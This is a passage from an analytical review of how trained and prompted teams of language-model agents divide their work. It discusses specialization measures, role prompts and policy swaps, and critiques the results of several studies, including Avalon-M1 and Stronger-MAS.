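| Congestion | Counts only if the task scores include it | Central to the prediction |
| Cost of changing jobs | Counts only if the task scores include it | Assumed to be zero |
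| Learning | Assumes the best possible division of effort | Assumes efficient agents |

The two theories can classify the same team differently. The two all-rounders who take turns at the pot are generalists under Mieczkowski and colleagues' theory, because they perform the same acts in the same proportions over a whole rollout. Under Amir and colleagues' theory, they are a mixed team if the reward depends on the agents' efforts at each moment, because one is always at the pot while the other is elsewhere. A team can therefore obtain a positive heterogeneity gain at each moment without any lasting division of labour.

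Building the kitchen's difficulties into the task scores partly translates between the theories. Suppose walking between workstations means that half of an agent's effort achieves only a quarter of what its full effort would. If each task's score is the sum of the squared efforts, two agents who split their time equally give each task a score of 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5, while a full-time cook and a full-time server give each task a score of 1. If the reward is the lower of the two scores, specializing raises it by 0.5, but it would add nothing if output were proportional to effort. A crowded workstation that wastes the second agent's effort can have a similar effect.

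Choosing such a score requires measuring how much work agents lose to walking and waiting in a particular kitchen. Amir and colleagues leave open how movement and other changes in the environment interact with the shape of the reward.

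## Division of labour in trained teams of language-model agents

Copies of one language model can work as a planner, a programmer and a reviewer at the same time, because each copy receives different instructions. The copies have the same weights θ and differ only in their context *c<sub>i</sub>*, the text that agent *i* has received and written so far. Each agent's policy is π(*a* | θ, *c<sub>i</sub>*), where the action *a* is a piece of text. One sentence in a prompt can give an agent a job, so a team may divide its work before any training, and some of the specialization that researchers measure after training may come from the prompts.

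### Comparing agents that write

The behavioural distance used for robots compares two policies on the same observation. If the observation includes the whole context, two copies of one model have a distance of zero, even if they do different jobs. An analyst could instead give both agents the same task but let each keep its own role instructions. The distance can then be positive, but it measures the effect of the instructions. The same problem arose with the agent index, which is a number rather than a paragraph of text.

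An agent's history is harder to separate from the agent. A programmer agent that has written half a program has that half in its context. Giving this context to the reviewer would turn the reviewer into a second programmer, and deleting it would leave the programmer with no record of its work.

Comparing distributions over texts is also difficult. If two agents have the same vocabulary, an analyst can estimate the KL divergence by sampling replies from one agent and adding up, for each token (a word or part of a word), how much less likely the other agent was to write it. But the total grows with the length of the reply. At 0.01 per token, a 10-token reply gives a divergence of 0.1 and a 1,000-token reply gives 10. Differences in wording also add to the total, so two programming agents that write the same function with different variable names can have a large divergence.

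Researchers therefore tend to count coarser categories, such as job titles, choices from a menu or whether a message contains an answer. The result then depends on which categories they choose, as it did with the left and right pots in the kitchen.

A role is assigned if an instruction states it, and emergent if the agents come to behave differently without such an instruction. A team may be only prompted, with its weights frozen, or trained on the results of its work. In *Stronger-MAS*, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained agents whose prompts assign their roles. In *Beyond Division of Labor*, Yang, Thakur and colleagues (2026) removed the role instructions from teams with frozen weights. The table compares these teams with two that appeared earlier.

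| Study | Source of the roles | Weights | Trained as a team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mao and Perrault | No role instructions | Shared base, with a separate add-on for each agent | Yes |
| *Avalon-M1* | One agent writes job descriptions for the others | Shared | Yes |
| Zhao and colleagues | The researchers' prompts and rewards | Separate or shared | Yes |
| Yang and colleagues | The researchers' prompts | Shared | No |

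### Cleaners and eaters

Mao and Perrault used models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. The agents in a team share a frozen base model, and each has its own adapter, a small set of extra trainable weights. At each decision, an agent reads a list of available actions, such as cleaning dirt or eating an apple, and picks one. An ordinary program then carries out the action over several time steps.

Training runs several episodes at once and gives each a score, called its advantage:

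A<sub>k</sub> = (R<sub>k</sub> − mean of all R) / (standard deviation of all R),

where R<sub>k</sub> is the team's reward in episode *k*. Every choice by every agent in that episode receives the same A<sub>k</sub>. If four episodes end with 4, 5, 7 and 8 soups, the best one has an advantage of 1.26, and training makes all the choices in it more likely, even one agent's choice to wait while its partner cooked. This may help explain the kitchen team described earlier, in which one agent did most of the work and the other mostly waited.

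The same training method produced a more convincing split in Cleanup, a game in which seven agents share a river and an orchard. Dirt builds up in the river, and apples regrow only while there is little of it. The team earns reward for eating apples and none for cleaning. In the trained team that Mao and Perrault examined, three agents ate about 57 to 60 apples each, three cleaned the river and ate none, and one barely moved. (The eaters' counts add up to more than 170, although the team averaged 93 apples per episode, so they probably cover more than one episode.)

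No agent was instructed to clean, and the eaters depended on some agent doing it. The weakness is that Mao and Perrault checked which agents did what in only one training run. They also did not copy or swap adapters between agents in the trained team, which would have tested how much the team depended on its particular cleaners.

They trained a team in which all seven agents shared one adapter. This team averaged 0.1 apples, and they conclude that one adapter cannot hold both roles. But their example prompts tell each agent its number, so a shared adapter could learn that agents 0, 4 and 5 should clean. In some training rounds, the shared team collected about 55 apples before its score dropped again. Training probably failed to keep a solution that one adapter could represent, much as it failed for shared networks given an agent index in the game that rewards agents for differing. This comparison,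 too, used a single training run per version.

Separate adapters did not guarantee fixed roles either. When the agents had to write out their actions instead of choosing from a list, all seven ate apples, and the agent that ate the most changed between episodes. That team averaged 60 apples, with a standard deviation of 48. A team can therefore do fairly well in Cleanup without permanent cleaners, though much less reliably.

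Waiting was useful in a third game, Commons Harvest, where apples grow on six patches and a patch dies when agents eat its last apple. An untrained team with the same menu destroyed all six patches by about step 200. After training, roughly two of the seven agents harvested while the others waited, and about 2.5 patches survived to step 400. The number of apples rose from 77 to 98.

An index that counts waiting as a task might give this team about the same score as the cook with the idle partner, even though waiting protects the apples here. But removing the agents that wait would probably not lower the reward, because absent agents don't eat apples either. The team benefits from having few harvesters, which does not require any agent to specialize in waiting.

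### Cooks tested alone

When Mao and Perrault tested their agents alone, those from the Asymmetric Advantages kitchen could still deliver soup, but those from the Forced Coordination kitchen could not. Only in Asymmetric Advantages can an agent reach everything needed for a soup from its own side.

A lone agent in Forced Coordination would deliver nothing even if it had learned the whole recipe, so its score of zero reflects only the layout. The team's deliveries are the evidence for cooperation, because each one required a hand-off across the counter.

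The menu also helps to divide the work in that kitchen. It hides any action whose target an agent cannot reach, so the agent beside the pots cannot choose to fetch onions from the dispenser. Two copies of one policy might do just as well by choosing sensibly from their different menus. Swapping the agents' adapters would show whether each agent has learned only the jobs on its own side.

### Partners that learned together

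Zhao and colleagues exchanged the policies of a trained pair of agents. In one of their tasks, two agents plan a path through a 10 × 10 grid. The prompts make one agent a tool user, which writes and runs code, and the other an executor, which checks the output and decides on the moves. Each agent's reward is the team's reward plus a reward for its own part of the work. The designers therefore assign the jobs through both the prompts and the rewards.

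The table shows how often a model with 1.7 billion parameters solved the task.

| Agents | Solved, % |
|---|---|
| One untrained agent | 5 |
| Two agents trained separately, each tested alone | 11 and 14.5 |
| The same two agents combined | 16 |
| Two agents trained together | 96 |
| The agents trained together, with their policies exchanged | 6 |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that joint training gave the agents distinct and complementary functions. They report that the tool user learned to write correct search algorithms, while the executor learned to interpret the results and correct the final list of moves. The jump from 16% to 96% shows that training the agents together matters a great deal. Agents trained separately had no chance to adapt to each other's messages.

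But the pair did not need separate weights. In the paper's main comparison, a jointly trained pair sharing one policy solved 96% of the tasks, and a pair with separate policies solved 97%. The shared policy still received a different prompt for each role, so this result leaves open whether the team needed two roles.

The drop to 6% after the exchange could have more than one cause. Each policy received a prompt it had not been trained on, so a former tool user might find a good route but write a program where the system expects a list of moves. Counting malformed replies would help distinguish such formatting errors from an inability to do the other job. Some of the loss could also come from working with an unfamiliar partner, so a useful control would be to replace the executor with one from another training run.

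The benefit of separate policies varied across other tasks. On three coding benchmarks, where one agent writes programs and the other writes tests, the small model scored 3.1, 1.0 and 3.0 percentage points higher with separate policies than with a shared one. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the difference between the two jobs, and suggest that a shared policy can be better in mathematics because the roles overlap. The small model's results partly fit this explanation, since it did better with a shared policy on two of three mathematics benchmarks. A larger, 8-billion-parameter model did better with separate policies on two of the three, by 7.0 and 4.8 points. Those two benchmarks have only 30 problems each, so a 7-point difference is about two problems.

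### Teams without role instructions

Yang and colleagues tested assigned roles directly by deleting the words that assign them in a team of three copies of one model. A Planner breaks down a problem, an Executor works out the answer and a Reviewer decides whether to submit it. If the answer is wrong, an evaluator that knows the correct solution gives the team a hint, and the agents can try again.

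Yang and colleagues tested three models on competition mathematics and two of them on a science benchmark. They kept the number of agents, their order and the total number of model calls the same. In the version without roles, all three agents received the same instruction to continue solving the problem together, so each agent's context differed from the others' only in its place in the order and the messages written before its turn.

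The study's main measure of specialization is functional collapse, which occurs when all three agents give their own final answer in the first cycle. Removing the roles largely eliminated specialization by this measure. But the prompt that replaced them also asked every agent for its current best answer, and that instruction explains much of the change. The measure also cannot distinguish three agents that each solve the problem from one that solves it and two that check the answer and repeat it.

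The team's first submitted answer was no less accurate without roles. This result does not depend on how one measures specialization, and it suggests that dividing the work did not help these models solve the problems. The team with roles sometimes deliberated for several cycles before its first submission because the Reviewer withheld approval, but this brought no measurable advantage.

After a wrong first answer, the teams without roles recovered more often in all five combinations of model and benchmark. Yang and colleagues traced the difference to the Reviewer, which withheld approval, so its team submitted answers and received hints less often. Among teams that had received the same number of verdicts from the evaluator, the recovery rates differed by only 0.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval that included zero.

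They then kept the role prompts but forced the team to submit an answer in every cycle. On 400 mathematics problems with one model, recovery rose from 19.8% to 61.3%, and they found no difference from the team without roles. The experiment was exploratory, but it is the clearest evidence that the rule for submitting answers mattered more than the division between planning and solving. A cautious Reviewer might be useful if each submission were expensive.

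In another version, the Planner had to fill in a form with no field for an answer, which enforced the division of labour. This did not improve overall accuracy, partly because 8% to 17% of runs ran out of retries because of invalid messages before finishing. A team can therefore follow its assigned roles more strictly without solving more problems.

The agents in these teams were not trained together, and each could presumably solve many of the problems alone. A trained team could learn to depend on its role prompts. Running the same deletion test on the path-planning agents would show whether their success depends on the roles or only on having learned to exchange useful messages.

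### A model that hires copies of itself

In *Avalon-M1*, one copy of a 120-billion-parameter model acts as chief executive. It receives the task, decides which specialists to hire and writes their titles and job descriptions, which the designers do not specify. Up to eight further copies then work in parallel, sharing files and a message board. As in Mao and Perrault's games, all the agents' choices receive the same advantage, calculated from the team's total reward. A single policy does both the hiring and the work, so any change in how roles are allocated must come from training that policy.

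Over 200 training steps, the mix of hired roles changed. The table gives the changes in percentage points.

| Field | Training tasks | Separate evaluation tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Building −25.8, lead +11.5, verification +13.5 | Building −7.7, lead +4.8, verification +5.1 |
| Science | Research −14.3 | Research −17.7, writing +9.3, verification +9.0 |
| Deep research | Research −10.9, verification +6.4 | Research −11.5, verification +7.4, writing +5.5 |
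| Business | Risk +5.8, building −4.2, execution −2.3 | Strategy and planning +7.2 |

The software shifts appeared in all 15 training environments, so a change in the mixture of tasks cannot explain them. They were less than half as large on the evaluation tasks, which suggests some of the hiring pattern was specific to the training environments. On business tasks, the pattern did not carry over at all.

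The designers imposed part of the structure. Every team starts with a chief executive, and the training penalizes teams that hire fewer agents than their budget allows. Before this training, the model had also learned from 38,374 examples produced by another language model. The researchers acknowledge that these choices, and the human organizations described in the original training data, may have influenced the roles. The team's rewards are better described as changing how the model hires than as leading it to invent roles. The penalty could even encourage the chief executive to hire agents it does not need, which it could easily call "verifiers".

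### Job titles and actual work

The section of *Avalon-M1* that reports these shifts does not explain how the researchers sorted hires into categories. Separate counts of leads and reviewers rely on job titles. A title is an instruction that an agent may not follow, so these counts need support from records of what the agents did.

Lead Engineers behaved differently from other specialists. Specialists read the lead's work log 15 times as often as any other specialist's. But the lead made twice as many tool calls for production work as the others and spent only 6.5% of its calls on coordination, compared with 31% for the rest, so it was not mainly a manager.

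If leads do much of the building, the 25.8-point fall in building roles in the software figures exaggerates the move away from building. Counting leads as builders would reduce the fall to 14.3 points. The tool calls suggest that teams were concentrating building in one agent, although the title counts seem to show management replacing it.

The teams' opening plans support this second description. Plans that divided the program into components for different agents fell from 71% to 36% of the total, while plans that gave the code to one main builder, with others testing and reviewing it, rose from 22% to 49%. A language model classified the plans, and its labels agreed with a human check 95% of the time.

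Reviewing also increased. The share of teams with at least one review rose from 40% to 67%, but this overstates the change because the average run also grew from 1.3 to 2.5 hours when the researchers raised the time limit. If reviews arrived at random at a constant hourly rate, the longer runs alone would raise the share to about 63%. The amount of text that agents wrote and read for reviews per hour is better evidence because it accounts for run length, and it rose from about 900 to 2,900 tokens.

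### Whether hiring improves the results

During training, the average score on 16 evaluation benchmarks rose from 46.3% to 51.8%. This rise does not establish that the new roles helped, because the average includes runs in which the model worked alone, and many abilities improved while the hiring changed. The researchers state that they have not resolved how much individual organizational practices contribute to performance.

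*Avalon-M1* compares an eight-hire team as a whole with a single agent, with a single agent that had to write as many tokens as the team, and with eight independent attempts from which another copy chose the best. The independent agents could not communicate, so they could not divide the work. The table gives scores in per cent.

| Benchmark | One agent | Team with up to eight hires | One agent, equal tokens | Eight independent attempts |
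|---|---|---|---|---|
| JobBench (professional work) | 21.4 | 37.0 | 33.0 | 25.2 |
| DRACO-Internal (research reports) | 50.5 | 57.4 | 56.0 | 50.4 |
| BrowseComp-Internal (finding facts online) | 19.3 | 28.0 | 20.7 | 35.8 |
| SWE-Bench Pro V2, hard tasks (software) | 27.5 | 23.5 | 29.4 | 25.5 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 48.3 | 41.6 | 42.7 | 49.4 |

The team did best on professional work and research reports, where agents can work on different parts and combine them. Independent attempts did better than the team at finding facts, where only one attempt has to succeed. In software, where the hiring had changed most, the eight-hire team did worse than a single agent on both benchmarks in the table. A team with up to two hires reached 35.3% on SWE-Bench Pro, so team size may be the problem. These benchmarks also differ from the long building projects used in training.

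Across the 14 benchmarks that included all these comparisons, the team's average lead over eight independent attempts was less than one percentage point. Its main advantage was speed. The researchers estimated that, without delays caused by busy servers, the independent attempts took about 1.8 times as long as the team, and the single agent with equal tokens took about three times as long. Training encouraged this speed indirectly, because each run had a time limit and a team that worked in parallel could earn more reward within it.

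The comparisons show that sharing work can save time, but not that the agents need different roles to do so. Eight identical agents with the same general instruction could still claim separate parts of a job on the message board. The comparisons don't include a team that keeps its agents, tools and message board but loses its titles and job descriptions. The researchers could also test the learned hiring by giving the final model hiring plans from early in training and measuring whether its scores fall or its work takes longer.
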